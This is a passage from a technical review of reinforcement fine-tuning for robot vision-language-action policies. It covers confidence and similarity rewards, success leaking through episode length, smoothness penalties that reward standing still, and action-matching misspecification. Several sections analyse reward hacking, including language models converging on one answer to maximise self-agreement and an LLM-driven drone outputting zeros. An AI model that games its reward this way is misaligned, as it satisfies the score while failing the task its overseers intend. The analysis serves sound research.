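Chen and colleagues analysed 2,000 OpenVLA-OFT rollouts on LIBERO and found that attempts with higher confidence succeeded more often. The same was true of StarVLA, another token-based model. In 2,000 rollouts of GR00T, a model that generates continuous actions from noise, the attempts chosen as references succeeded 96% of the time, compared with about 64% overall. Among the remaining attempts, those more similar to the references generally succeeded more often. T2VLA needs both relationships, because a successful reference is of little use unless similar attempts also tend to succeed.

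On LIBERO-Spatial, the correlation between the policy's confidence and its success rose from 0.58 at the start of training to 0.80 after 100 steps and 0.86 after 200. There was no sign that training made the policy confident in its mistakes. However, the policy improved in this run, and the same measurement in a run that failed would be more informative.

*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) found no useful relationship between confidence and success in a related test. Godwin ran the original OpenVLA on LIBERO's ten long tasks and measured its confidence after 130 and 260 steps of each attempt. The measure was the model's confidence in the least certain of the seven action numbers at each step, averaged over the steps so far. A randomly chosen failure had lower confidence than a randomly chosen success only 43% of the time at step 130 and 47% at step 260, no better than the 50% expected by chance.

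The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the models and confidence measures differ. *CalVLA* also scores attempts that are still in progress. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that token probabilities can help estimate success, but that their reliability varies between models, task suites and stages of an attempt. Confidence may become more reliable once the robot has made some progress.

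Godwin then trained the policy to be more confident in successful attempts than in failed ones, which required reports of which attempts succeeded. After this training, the same measure ranked a success above a failure more often, 73% of the time, but average task success fell from 58% to 55%.

### How an attempt's length can reveal its outcome

T2VLA also differs from the other study by measuring confidence over whole attempts. If success ends an attempt early, the attempt can look more confident just because it ended early.

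Suppose two attempts have an action probability of 80% throughout the first 100 steps. One picks up the banana at step 100, and the simulator stops it with a confidence of −0.22. The other misses and continues to the limit of 500 steps. If its actions have a probability of 50% in the unfamiliar states that follow, its confidence falls to

$$\frac{100\log 0.8+400\log 0.5}{500}=-0.60.$$

The policy was equally confident in both attempts up to the moment of success. The difference arose only because the simulator stopped one of them. T2VLA would choose the successful attempt as the reference, although its reward never uses the success report directly.

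LIBERO attempts appear to end when the robot succeeds. Chen and colleagues say that the environment determines an attempt's length, and *CalVLA* could score only the attempts still running at step 260. The 500 attempts in *CalVLA* averaged 406 steps. If the 257 failures ran to 500 steps, T2VLA's limit for OpenVLA-OFT, the 243 successes averaged only about 306. Chen and colleagues don't say whether success ends an attempt in RoboTwin.

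This doesn't show that the leak causes T2VLA's gains. The policy may also be less confident in failed attempts before they go wrong. Chen and colleagues don't report either of two experiments that could separate these explanations. One would continue every attempt to the same length, even after success. The other would calculate confidence over the same number of early steps for every attempt.

Training the policy on attempts in a world model raised success on LIBERO-Spatial only from 61.2% to 63.3%. A missing success signal or errors in the predicted images could explain the small gain, and the paper doesn't say what ended those attempts.

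The leak would matter most on a physical robot, where no simulator stops the arm when the banana leaves the table. Either someone would have to stop it, which amounts to reporting success, or every attempt would have to run for a fixed time. T2VLA's results don't show how well the method would work with fixed-length attempts.

### Failure from a weak start

Chen and colleagues also started from policies that had seen only one demonstration per task. Success rates rose from 63.6% to 84.0% on LIBERO-Spatial, from 54.9% to 74.6% on Object, and from 59.6% to 83.6% on Goal, but fell from 17.3% to 11.0% on LIBERO-Long. SimpleVLA-RL reached 91.7% on LIBERO-Long from one demonstration per task, so the policy could still learn those tasks when it was told whether it had succeeded.

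At a success rate of 17.3%, about 22% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, assuming every attempt has the same chance of succeeding. The share is higher if some tasks are harder than others. In a group with no success, even the most confident attempt is a failure.

Confidence can also favour attempts that make less progress. In one LIBERO-Long group that Chen and colleagues plotted, the chosen reference covered only the early part of the movement, and attempts that went further received lower rewards. The researchers attribute this to the policy being more certain in the familiar early states than in the later ones. Training then rewarded the other attempts for staying close to the start too.

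Confidence still correlated with success in LIBERO's long tasks when the policy succeeded only about 17% of the time. But a correlation across a whole suite could arise because the policy is more confident and more successful on easier tasks. It doesn't show that the most confident attempt at a given task is better than the others, which T2VLA requires.

Some versions of T2VLA failed even with a strong starting policy. On LIBERO-Long, training collapsed within 100 epochs in a version that always weighted the new reference and the pool equally. It also collapsed in a version that put all the weight on the new reference when its confidence was at least the pool's average, and on the pool otherwise. These versions' reported success rates, 88.3% and 87.5%, are slightly above the starting 86.5%, so they were probably measured before the collapse.

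Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to abrupt changes in the training signal. This could explain the result for the version that switches between references, but not for the one with equal weights, which never change. Using only the new reference reached 94.5%, and using only the pool reached 93.0%, so it is surprising that a fixed mixture of the two failed. Each setting has only one reported result, so repeated runs are needed to tell whether the weighting caused the collapse or training is unstable regardless of the weighting.

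### Why confidence rewards strengthen existing habits

The simplest case is a policy that receives $\log\pi(a)$ as its reward for choosing action $a$. Its expected reward is

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a),$$

which is the negative of its entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. The maximum is zero, and the policy reaches it by always choosing the same action, whether or not that action works.

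The starting policy determines which action wins. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, analyse an idealised update that multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta A}$, where $A$ is its advantage and $\eta$ is the step size. With a log-probability reward, this becomes

$$\pi_{k+1}(a)\propto\pi_k(a)^{1+\eta}.$$

Suppose a policy chooses between two grasps with probabilities of 60% and 40%. With $\eta=0.5$, the more likely grasp reaches 89% after four updates and 99% after six. This makes the policy reliable if that grasp works, but if only the other grasp works, the policy almost stops trying it.

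T2VLA's similarity reward has a similar weakness. If all eight attempts are identical, each has a similarity of 1 to the reference and receives the maximum reward before the KL penalty, even if the arm never moves. Training can therefore increase the reward by making attempts more alike without making them more successful, although the KL penalty discourages this.

### Language models that learn from their own answers

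Researchers have studied this problem more thoroughly in language models. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) has a model answer each mathematics problem 64 times and treats the most common answer as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Training on these rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set.

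On AIME, the majority answer was initially right for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 40 and the model answers 12, 12, 12, 15, 17, 20, 21 and 30. The majority answer of 12 is wrong, but the other five answers are also wrong, so their reward of 0 is correct.

This makes the reward look more reliable than it is. GRPO reinforces the answers that earn 1, which in this example are the three wrong answers of "12". *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the share of such a popular wrong answer can grow from round to round, and uses an outside tool to correct it. T2VLA lacks even the partial protection of lucky hits, because it scores every attempt by its closeness to the reference. If the reference is itself a failed attempt, the other attempts closest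 to it still earn the most.

Zuo and colleagues also found smaller gains on harder problems. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45.4 points on the easiest problems and 16.8 on the hardest. They attribute the smaller gains to a lack of prior knowledge, which fits T2VLA's failure on LIBERO-Long.

Longer training can undo the gains. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) also rewards agreement with the majority answer. On two training sets, this method did about as well as reinforcement learning with correct answers. On DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then declined. The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem. This is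 reward hacking, since perfect agreement earns the full reward even if the answer is wrong.

The reward in *No Free Lunch* is even closer to T2VLA's confidence, since one of its three versions is the average log-probability of the output. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 training steps and then fell. One model's correct answers on MATH-500 went from 291 to 289 after 20 steps and to 235 after 40. The early improvement came from formatting, as answers in the wrong format dropped from 67 to 3. Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little.

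T2VLA's early gains could have a similar source. A policy that can already grasp the banana but acts erratically would succeed more often just by acting more consistently. Greater consistency is a real improvement, but the gains soon reach a limit, and it doesn't teach the policy grasps it never tries.

### When does training collapse?

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards based on certainty or agreement. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. When this happened depended more on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness than on the details of the method. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), there is still no formal account of when majority answers are reliable enough to learn from.

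Training on a small set of problems is less likely to cause collapse. He and colleagues found that it avoided collapse even when all the model's initial majority answers were wrong. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model soon agrees with itself on a few problems and then has nothing left to learn, whereas with a steady supply of new problems it keeps being rewarded for a shortcut that works on all of them. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes a race between settling on a separate answer to each problem and developing a habit shared across problems. Adding problems slows the settling, but the shared habit does not slow.

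T2VLA's results come from LIBERO suites of only ten tasks each, so they may not hold with many more tasks. A robot trained on thousands of tasks might have more opportunity to learn one movement that makes its attempts agree, such as stopping early. Nobody has yet tested T2VLA at that scale.

The remedies for language models mostly limit the policy's influence over its own reward. Shafayat and colleagues kept training stable, with similar accuracy, by using fixed majority answers from the original model. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also separates the reward from the current policy and adds a second view of the data. T2VLA's pool limits the policy's influence only partly, because it keeps old attempts but replaces them whenever the policy becomes more confident.

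Shafayat and colleagues also delayed the collapse by training on the easiest third of the problems. Stopping early worked too, but they needed a small set of problems with known answers to tell when accuracy had peaked. The equivalent for a robot would be to have someone check whether a few attempts succeeded. This would take much less work than checking every attempt, but training would again depend on an outside report of success.

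## Rewarding smoothness and low effort

T2VLA scores each attempt by comparing it with other attempts. A simpler rule scores each movement on its own, by how smooth it is or how little energy it uses. This rule needs no reference action or judge, and it can protect a robot from damage. But it contains no information about the task, so a robot can earn the highest score by doing nothing.

### Three penalties on movement

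Engineers usually write these rewards as penalties, each multiplied by a weight and subtracted from the task reward:

$$P_{\text{change}}=\sum_t\|a_t-a_{t-1}\|^2,\qquad P_{\text{jerk}}=\sum_t\frac{\|\alpha_t-\alpha_{t-1}\|}{\Delta t},\qquad P_{\text{energy}}=\sum_t\big|\tau_t^{\top}\dot q_t\big|\,\Delta t.$$

Here $a_t$ is the command at step $t$, $\alpha_t$ is the hand's acceleration and $\Delta t$ is the duration of a step. *Jerk* is the rate at which acceleration changes. Multiplying the joint torques $\tau_t$ by the joint speeds $\dot q_t$ gives mechanical power.

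The change penalty mainly prevents oscillation. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe how commands that swing back and forth wear out parts, endanger the hardware and waste energy. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) trained a real quadrotor's policy to give smoother commands, and its power consumption fell by almost 80%. The jerk penalty targets sudden changes in force, which can shake the hand or require more torque than the motors can supply. The energy penalty saves power and discourages needless movement.

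The absolute value in the energy penalty matters because mechanical power can be negative, for example when an outside force pushes a joint against its motor. Without the absolute value, negative power would turn the penalty into a bonus. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) uses the absolute value so that the policy can't earn reward from errors in the simulation of contact.

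A method without rollouts can calculate the change penalty and the jerk of the commanded motion from a proposed action chunk alone. It can't measure energy, because the torques depend on the arm's load and on what the arm touches. It would also miss a jump between two of the policy's chunks, since the robot never executes one after the other.

### When doing nothing scores best

A robot that repeats the same command has a change penalty of zero. Any motion with constant acceleration has zero jerk, even steady movement in the wrong direction. A robot that doesn't move does no mechanical work.

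Suppose an arm has five steps to pick up a banana, and each command sets the hand's vertical speed. A successful grasp might use the speeds −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1, with the gripper closing during the pause. For simplicity, each step lasts one unit of time, squared speed stands in for energy, and the penalties ignore the gripper and anything before the first command. The speeds change by 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the change penalty is 2. These changes are also the accelerations, which change by 1, 0 and −1, so the jerk penalty is also 2.

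| Behaviour | Speeds | Change | Jerk | Energy | Reward at weights of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motionless arm | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady rise away from the banana | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Successful grasp | −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | −0.8 |

The grasp scores worst, although it is the only useful behaviour of the three. Adding a reward of $w$ for success raises its score to $w-0.8$, so it scores higher than keeping the arm still only if $w$ is greater than 0.8.

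That threshold assumes the grasp always works. If it works with probability $p$ and incurs a penalty of 0.8 either way, its average reward is $pw-0.8$, which is positive only if $w$ exceeds $0.8/p$. For a policy that succeeds one time in ten, the success reward has to exceed 8. A value of $w$ that suits a skilled policy can therefore lead an unskilled one to learn not to attempt the grasp.

GRPO makes this harder to avoid. Suppose four attempts all fail, one because the arm never moved and three after a full grasping motion. Their rewards are 0, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.8, which give advantages of 1.73 for the motionless attempt and −0.58 for the others. Penalty weights a hundred times smaller would give the same advantages. A small weight keeps the penalties from outweighing the task reward only in groups where the attempts also differ in their task reward.

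Changing the form of the reward doesn't remove the problem. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) replaces the change penalty with a positive reward, averaging $e^{-|a_{j,t}-a_{j,t-1}|/\sigma}$ over the joints $j$, so a joint whose command stays the same earns the maximum at every step. *Shape Your Body* (2026) sets negative totals to zero before adding a bonus for staying upright. In the banana example, with a success reward of 0.5, clipping at zero would give grasping and standing still the same total.

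Under a more realistic energy model, even holding still can use energy. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues, 2023) includes the energy that motors lose as heat when they exert torque. In its model, a stationary joint holding one newton metre wastes about 0.2 watts. An arm trained on this penalty alone would do best by settling into a resting position, and would still not learn to pick up a banana.

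### Keeping the task worth the effort

Solo12 is a small four-legged robot that has to follow a commanded velocity. Aractingi and colleagues found that with all the penalties in place, it could learn to ignore the command and stand still. They fixed this by multiplying the penalties by a factor that slowly rises from zero to one, so the robot learns to walk first and then to do so with less effort. Training with a weight of 4 on power loss instead of 0 reduced power from 17.7 to 10.2 watts, but still increased the velocity error from 7.9% to 14.5%.

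Ahn and colleagues also increase the penalty gradually, but put it in the policy's training loss instead of the reward. In all ten comparisons, covering five simulated tasks with two learning algorithms each, their policies earned more task reward and oscillated less than the unpenalised ones. They mention earlier findings that a change penalty in the reward can increase oscillation when task rewards are rare.

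Other designs change the task reward. One entry described in *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019), a collection of solutions to a simulated walking challenge, multiplied the penalty for not moving by eight. Standing still then scored slightly below zero, while moving at the right speed scored 10. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) rewards a legged robot for reaching its target only at the end of an attempt, so the robot can move more gently along the way without losing that reward. Because this reward comes late, the method adds a second reward early in training for exploring.

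For VLA models, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothVLA*, multiply smoothness by success:

$$R=I_{\text{success}}\Big(1-0.2\,\overline{\text{jerk}}\Big),$$

where $I_{\text{success}}$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\overline{\text{jerk}}$ is the average over the attempt. If every attempt in a group fails, every reward is zero and GRPO doesn't reinforce the motionless one. If every attempt succeeds, the smoothest gets the highest advantage. The abstract describes this reward as needing no environment feedback, but the formula contains a success report and the jerk comes from rollouts.

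The experiments give some reason to include such a term. Ordinary reinforcement learning of OpenVLA on LIBERO produced an average jerk of 0.402 m/s³, compared with 0.374 after SFT. SmoothVLA's motion was 13.8% smoother than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. On LIBERO-Spatial, success averaged 85.6% with the jerk term and 84.5% without it over five runs. The difference was larger in altered scenes, such as those with a new object layout, where success was 64.4% with the term and 55.7% without it. The jerk term evidently didn't reduce success here, though it isn't obvious why it should help with a new layout.

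### A drone that learned to output zeros

Filatov, Fedorov and Filatova (2026), in *Discrete Action Space as a Prerequisite for GRPO Convergence*, show how a jerk penalty can go wrong even alongside task rewards. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, to fly a simulated quadrotor. The model wrote three velocities as numbers, 25 times a second. Its reward had seven terms, covering progress, distance to the target, reaching it, closest approach, alignment, idling and jerk. The jerk term was

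$$r_t^{\text{jerk}}=-0.10\,\frac{\|\alpha_t-\alpha_{t-1}\|}{0.04},$$

so changing the acceleration by 0.4 m/s² between two steps cost one point.

This term is highest when the velocity never changes. Writing three zeros at every step achieves that, and the language model already tended to write the digit 0. After about 60 training steps, at least 99% of its answers began with 0, and the policy settled on [0, 0, 0] despite the penalty for idling. Its entropy fell from 0.35 to 0.03. In testing, the drone neither flew to its target nor resisted the wind, and its success rate was 0%.

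Removing the jerk term stopped the collapse, but the policy still didn't learn. Its reward moved between −5 and 1.5 over 64 steps with no upward trend. Removing the KL penalty had much the same effect.

Training worked once the model had to choose one of five words ("cruise", "brake", "hover", "aggressive" or "anti_wind") instead of writing velocities, so it could no longer write [0, 0, 0]. Each word selected settings for a PID controller, a standard feedback controller that steers using the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. With the jerk penalty still in place, success reached 98.6% after 64 training steps and 100% after 256.

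However, most of the performance came from the PID controller. A separate rule also selected the "anti_wind" settings whenever the drone got stuck near its target. With better settings, a single PID controller reached 100% without a language model and produced slightly less jerk than the trained system at the same speed limit. The experiment shows that the new interface avoided the collapse, but not that GRPO taught the model much about flying.

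The title's claim about discrete actions also needs some caution. VLA-RFT and the unicycle policy of Pfrommer and colleagues both used GRPO with continuous actions, but both started from reasonable policies learned by imitation, whereas Filatov and colleagues describe no imitation stage. These results suggest that the starting policy may matter as much as the form of the actions, though they don't refute the claim, because neither policy is a small language model.

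This system's failure shows a hazard of the jerk term. But because the system had a simulator and task rewards, the failure is not evidence that a method without environment feedback would fail the same way.

### How saving energy can produce a natural gait

With a clear task reward, an energy penalty can do more than protect the motors. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a four-legged robot to move at a target speed $v^*$ with the reward

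$$r=-20\,|v_x-v^*|-v_y^2-\omega^2-0.04\,\tau^{\top}\dot q+20\,v^*,$$

where $v_x$ is its forward speed, $v_y$ its sideways speed and $\omega$ its turning speed. The last term is a bonus for staying upright.

A robot that stands still loses $20v^*$ for its speed error and gains $20v^*$ for staying upright, so it earns zero. At a target of 0.9 m/s, a robot moving exactly as required earns 18 minus 0.04 times its power in watts, which is more than it earns by standing still as long as its power stays below 450 watts. Even so, the robot first learned to stand still, around epoch 500 of 15,000, and then began to walk.

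The robot learned different gaits for different target speeds. It walked at 0.375 m/s, trotted at 0.9 m/s and bounced at 1.5 m/s, with all four feet off the ground for about half of each bounce. The same gaits appeared on the real robot. Nothing in the reward described a gait, and training used no demonstrations. The speed term rewarded the robot for matching the target speed, and the energy term favoured the gait that used the least energy at that speed. In simulation, the learned walk used 65% less energy per metre than a conventional controller, the trot 47% less, and the bounce only 3% less.

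When Fu and colleagues removed the energy term, the robot tapped its feet rapidly, which they say could burn out real motors. Even with the energy term, all ten policies trained on flat ground instead of slightly uneven terrain developed unnatural, unstable gaits, and training one policy for all speeds from scratch produced only walking and trotting.

This success may not carry over easily to grasping. A walking robot's task reward rises with every small improvement in speed, but an arm that almost grasps the banana may get no task reward at all. The arm can then improve its score more easily by saving energy than by learning to grasp.

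### Grading how well a robot performs

Success is also an incomplete measure of a robot's behaviour. One arm might place a cup smoothly, while another drops it twice and jerks it into place. To study such differences, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Eval-Actions*, collected more than 13,000 real-robot attempts at over 150 tasks. Ten experts graded more than 6,000 of these attempts from 1 to 10, considering task completion, smoothness, visible collisions and efficiency.

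Liu and colleagues then measured how closely simpler scores matched the experts' ranking. A success label alone had a rank correlation of 0.53. A formula that combined completion, smoothness, collisions and time with fixed weights reached 0.78. Tuning its weights to expert rankings raised this to 0.90, about the same as one expert's agreement with the others (0.91). Physical measurements therefore help judge quality, but people have to decide how much each one matters.

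Policies can rank differently on quality than on success. In 100 attempts each, a policy called RDT succeeded 56% of the time and one called ACT 40%, but ACT had the higher average quality score (3.70 versus 2.43). The quality scores came from a trained evaluator, not directly from the experts, and its training data included attempts by both policies.

In unclear cases, the experts first considered whether the robot had completed the task, then adjusted the grade for smoothness and efficiency. SmoothVLA's reward similarly gives credit for smoothness only after a success. Using the tuned *Eval-Actions* formula as a reward would likewise require a person or system to report success, as well as expert rankings to set its weights.

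## How a policy can match actions and still fail the task

A robot's movement can closely follow the operator's and still miss the banana. LifeLong-RFT may score that movement highly because its reward compares commands and contains nothing about the banana. This mismatch between what the reward scores and what the designer wants is called reward misspecification, and it is present in the formula before training begins.

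The policy may exploit the mismatch, which is called reward hacking. In the earlier example, the policy copies the operator's path two centimetres too high and closes the gripper above the banana. If the policy was still learning to follow the path, this is an ordinary error that the reward barely penalises, and more training should help. If training moved the policy there because missing the banana earned more reward than grasping it, this is hacking, and more training makes it worse. The drone that learned to output zeros under a jerk penalty was also reward hacking.

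### Four assumptions behind action matching

The argument for action matching rests on four premises:

1. The operator's recorded action is good.
2. No other action is as good.
3. A small departure from the recorded action has a small effect.
4. When the policy acts, it meets situations like the recorded ones.

If the recorded actions are good, small errors do little harm, and the situations are familiar, a policy with a nearly perfect score should succeed. If no other action is as good as the recorded one, a low score should mean a worse action. When these assumptions don't hold, action matching can give high scores to actions that don't work or low scores to actions that do.

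### Recorded actions that aren't worth copying

Operators hesitate, fumble and correct themselves. If an operator knocks a banana aside and then picks it up, the recording ends in success, but its reference actions include the movement that hit the banana. LifeLong-RFT gives a policy the full reward of 1.1 for reproducing that movement.

Discarding failed demonstrations doesn't remove this movement, because it occurs in a demonstration that succeeded. Removing it requires judging individual steps. SRPO did this for its real arm by giving more weight to actions that advanced the task, and PLARE has Gemini compare short segments. Both methods reintroduce a trained network as the judge.

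Whether an action is good can also depend on how well the next ones are carried out. A skilled operator might bring the gripper in fast because she can correct the last centimetre by eye. A policy with poorer aim would do better to approach slowly, but it gets the highest reward for copying the fast approach, because the reward doesn't account for the missed grasp that follows.

### Good actions that score badly

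Often several actions would work equally well. In the obstacle example, a policy that passes on the left loses reward whenever the recorded operator went right. SimpleVLA-RL's policy learned to push a can to a pot, although every demonstration showed the can being carried there. An action-matching reward would have discouraged pushing.

Teaching a robot only one way to do a task is reasonable as long as the robot can keep to that way. If the banana rolls, the best action may be one that no operator took in a similar-looking scene. Action matching can also discourage good alternatives during training. If one of eight sampled chunks begins a different but sound grasp, it scores below clumsy copies of the operator's movement, and GRPO makes it less likely. Hung and colleagues suspected a problem of this kind when they tested NORA-1.5 on a real arm, where ranking chunks by distance alone added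 one success in 130 trials.

### A small error at the wrong moment

Suppose an operator carries the banana to a plate and opens the gripper at the fourth of five steps. One proposed chunk opens the gripper on time, but its six pose numbers are all off by 0.05 throughout. Another has exactly the right motion but opens the gripper one step early, when the banana may still be short of the plate. Under LifeLong-RFT's trajectory formula they score

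$$R_{\text{offset}}=0.8\,e^{-5\times0.05}+0.2=0.823,\qquad R_{\text{early}}=\frac{4\times1+0.8}{5}=0.96.$$

The chunk that may drop the banana scores higher, even though the offset is probably harmless in open space. Even if the commands are displacements that add up, the total error after five steps is only a quarter of one full-scale command.

The total reward also includes the token score, which could reverse this ranking. After weighting, the two trajectory scores differ by only 0.041, while one matching token adds 0.07 in a ten-token chunk. But with the FAST rounding used earlier, the tokens can widen the gap. A constant offset changes the lowest-frequency integer of each pose dimension, which makes six changes. With 1 for a closed gripper and −1 for an open one, the early release turns the gripper's integers from 4, 19, −6, −5 and 6 into −4, 19, 6, −5 and −6, which makes three. If each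 changed integer has its own token and nothing shifts, the offset chunk matches four tokens of ten and the early release matches seven:

| Proposed chunk | Token score | Trajectory score | Total with format score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | 1 | 1.100 |
| Gripper opens one step early | 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.878 |
| Pose off by 0.05 throughout | 0.4 | 0.823 | 0.627 |

Different token boundaries would give different totals, but the reward has no reason to favour the safer chunk.

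An exact copy still gets the highest reward, so training pushes towards it whenever the policy samples one. But if a group contains four chunks with the offset and four that release early, the early releases get an advantage of +1 and the offset chunks get −1. The update then makes the policy more likely to drop the banana, which is the start of reward hacking caused by a misspecified reward.

Giving the gripper more weight would reduce the problem, but in this example its share of the trajectory score would have to rise from 0.2 to just over 0.5 before the early release scored lower. That weight would also apply when the gripper closes slightly early in empty air, where the timing hardly matters.

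In *OGPO*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error in simulation by disturbing several policies on LIBERO for 20 steps in each attempt. With random noise of up to 0.1 in the arm commands, and more in the gripper command, the policy $\pi_0$ succeeded 81.5% of the time. When they reversed its gripper commands instead, it succeeded 9.3% of the time. The arm noise averages 0.05 in size, as in the example, but random errors partly cancel, unlike the constant offset there. Reversing the gripper commands for 20 steps is also much harsher than releasing one step early.

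Other policies did better. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 85.2% of attempts with the noise and 84.4% with the reversed gripper. The harm from a gripper error therefore depends heavily on whether the policy can pick the object up again, which comparing two chunks doesn't measure.

### Do position errors grow or fade?

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured what happens to small position errors in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At each tested moment, Goyal altered the first action by about as much as a trained policy typically errs, or by a substitute value for two tasks without a policy. The simulator then replayed the remaining actions unchanged. If $\Delta_j$ is the distance from an undisturbed run after $j$ steps, the growth rate $\lambda$ is the slope in

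$$\log\Delta_j\approx\alpha+\lambda j,$$

where $\alpha$ depends on the size of the initial error. A positive $\lambda$ means that the error grows. To count as growing or shrinking, an error had to change at a rate that would at least double or halve it over 24 steps, with a statistically clear direction.

On recorded demonstrations, errors grew at 3% to 31% of the tested moments, depending on the task, and shrank at no more than 5.5%. At the remaining moments, the change was too small or too uncertain to classify. The median growth rate for moving a can was 0.009 per step, which enlarges an error by about a quarter over 24 steps. For hanging a tool, which requires a precise insertion, the median was 0.026, which nearly doubles an error over the same number of steps.

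Most of the growth came early, and then the distance tended to level off. Over the first eight steps alone, 40% to 85% of moments counted as growing. Some of this early rise may be the arm taking a few steps to carry out the altered command. Small position errors therefore don't usually explode within a chunk, but they seldom disappear. The experiment didn't alter the gripper command, so it didn't test the effect of early releases.

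Goyal also trained a network to predict from camera images and joint readings whether an error would grow. On recorded demonstrations and policy attempts, the network scored between 0.63 and 0.94 at ranking growing errors above shrinking ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An action-matching reward could use such predictions to penalise errors more heavily when they are likely to grow. The reward would then be less simple, because a trained network would again affect the score.

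### How errors carry a robot off the recorded path

When a chunk ends slightly off the operator's path, the policy receives a slightly unfamiliar image. Its next chunk may then be a little worse, which makes the following image even less familiar. Researchers call this *compounding error*. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting bound on a policy's losses grows with the square of the task's length.

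Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step on the operator's path, and never acts correctly again after its first mistake. Over 100 steps, the expected number of bad steps is at most

$$0.001\times(100+99+\dots+1)=5.05.$$

If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.1. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the bound to about 20. A policy that can recover from its mistakes makes far fewer than this bound allows.

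This calculation treats every action as right or wrong, which suits choosing words better than controlling movement. A policy's continuous commands almost never match the operator's exactly, so it makes a small error at nearly every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that these errors can grow exponentially, even when the operator acts smoothly and predictably. In the problems they construct, the lower bound on execution error grows like $1.05^H$ times the error achievable on the demonstrations, where $H$ is the number of steps, until it reaches a limit. Over 100 steps, that factor is about 130.

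The proof uses situations that the operator never enters. In a simplified version, a sideways error $x_t$ develops as

$$x_{t+1}=\xi\rho\,x_t+u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the policy's correction, $\rho$ is greater than 1 and $\xi$ is either +1 or −1. The operator never drifts sideways, so the recordings don't reveal $\xi$. With $\rho=1.1$, a correction of $-1.1x_t$ removes the error at once if $\xi$ is +1. If $\xi$ is −1, it multiplies the error by −2.2 at each step, so one millimetre becomes about five centimetres in five steps. The opposite correction fails in the opposite case, and making no correction lets the error grow by 10% per step. The full proof uses more dimensions and a system in which errors would fade if the policy did nothing.

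The result applies when the learner doesn't know how the robot and objects respond to commands. The policy must also be smooth, depend only on the current state and, if it is random, have the same noise distribution everywhere. Under these conditions the result holds for any learning algorithm, so replacing SFT with GRPO and an action-matching reward wouldn't avoid the problem. LifeLong-RFT's policy doesn't meet these conditions, because it executes actions in chunks and its randomness varies with the image.

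Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that when errors can grow without any action from the policy, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential error growth on every problem, whatever form its policy takes. Discrete tokens do not necessarily prevent this, since rounding errors can also grow exponentially. Both proofs concern worst cases, so they do not establish that errors grow exponentially in a particular task such as picking up a banana.

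They also trained policies on a simulated version of their hard problem. As ordinary imitation training continued, the error on held-out demonstrations fell, but the policy performed worse when run. Policies that predicted chunks of actions did better, and their errors did not grow exponentially.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain this advantage in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. If errors fade by themselves, a long enough chunk gives them time to fade before the policy reacts and possibly makes them worse. They argue that errors usually do fade when the commands specify the hand's position, because a low-level controller keeps pulling the hand towards that position. However, Goyal rarely found clear fading. The type of command may explain some of the difference, since an error in a displacement command leaves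 the hand shifted, while an error in a position command is corrected when the next one pulls the hand back.

A policy could also correct its errors by replanning. Goyal let policies replan at every step after the disturbance. Replanning often stopped an error from clearly growing, but almost never made a growing error shrink. The policies had learned from ordinary demonstrations, which contain few examples of recovery.

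LifeLong-RFT's 95.6% success rate on LIBERO shows that compounding errors don't always make a policy fail the task. But LIBERO's test scenes closely resemble its demonstrations, so it is an easy test of the assumption that the policy will meet familiar situations.

### Similar errors, different success rates

An action-matching reward uses an open-loop evaluation as a training target. If low error on recorded frames reliably predicted task success, weaknesses in the four premises would matter little in practice.

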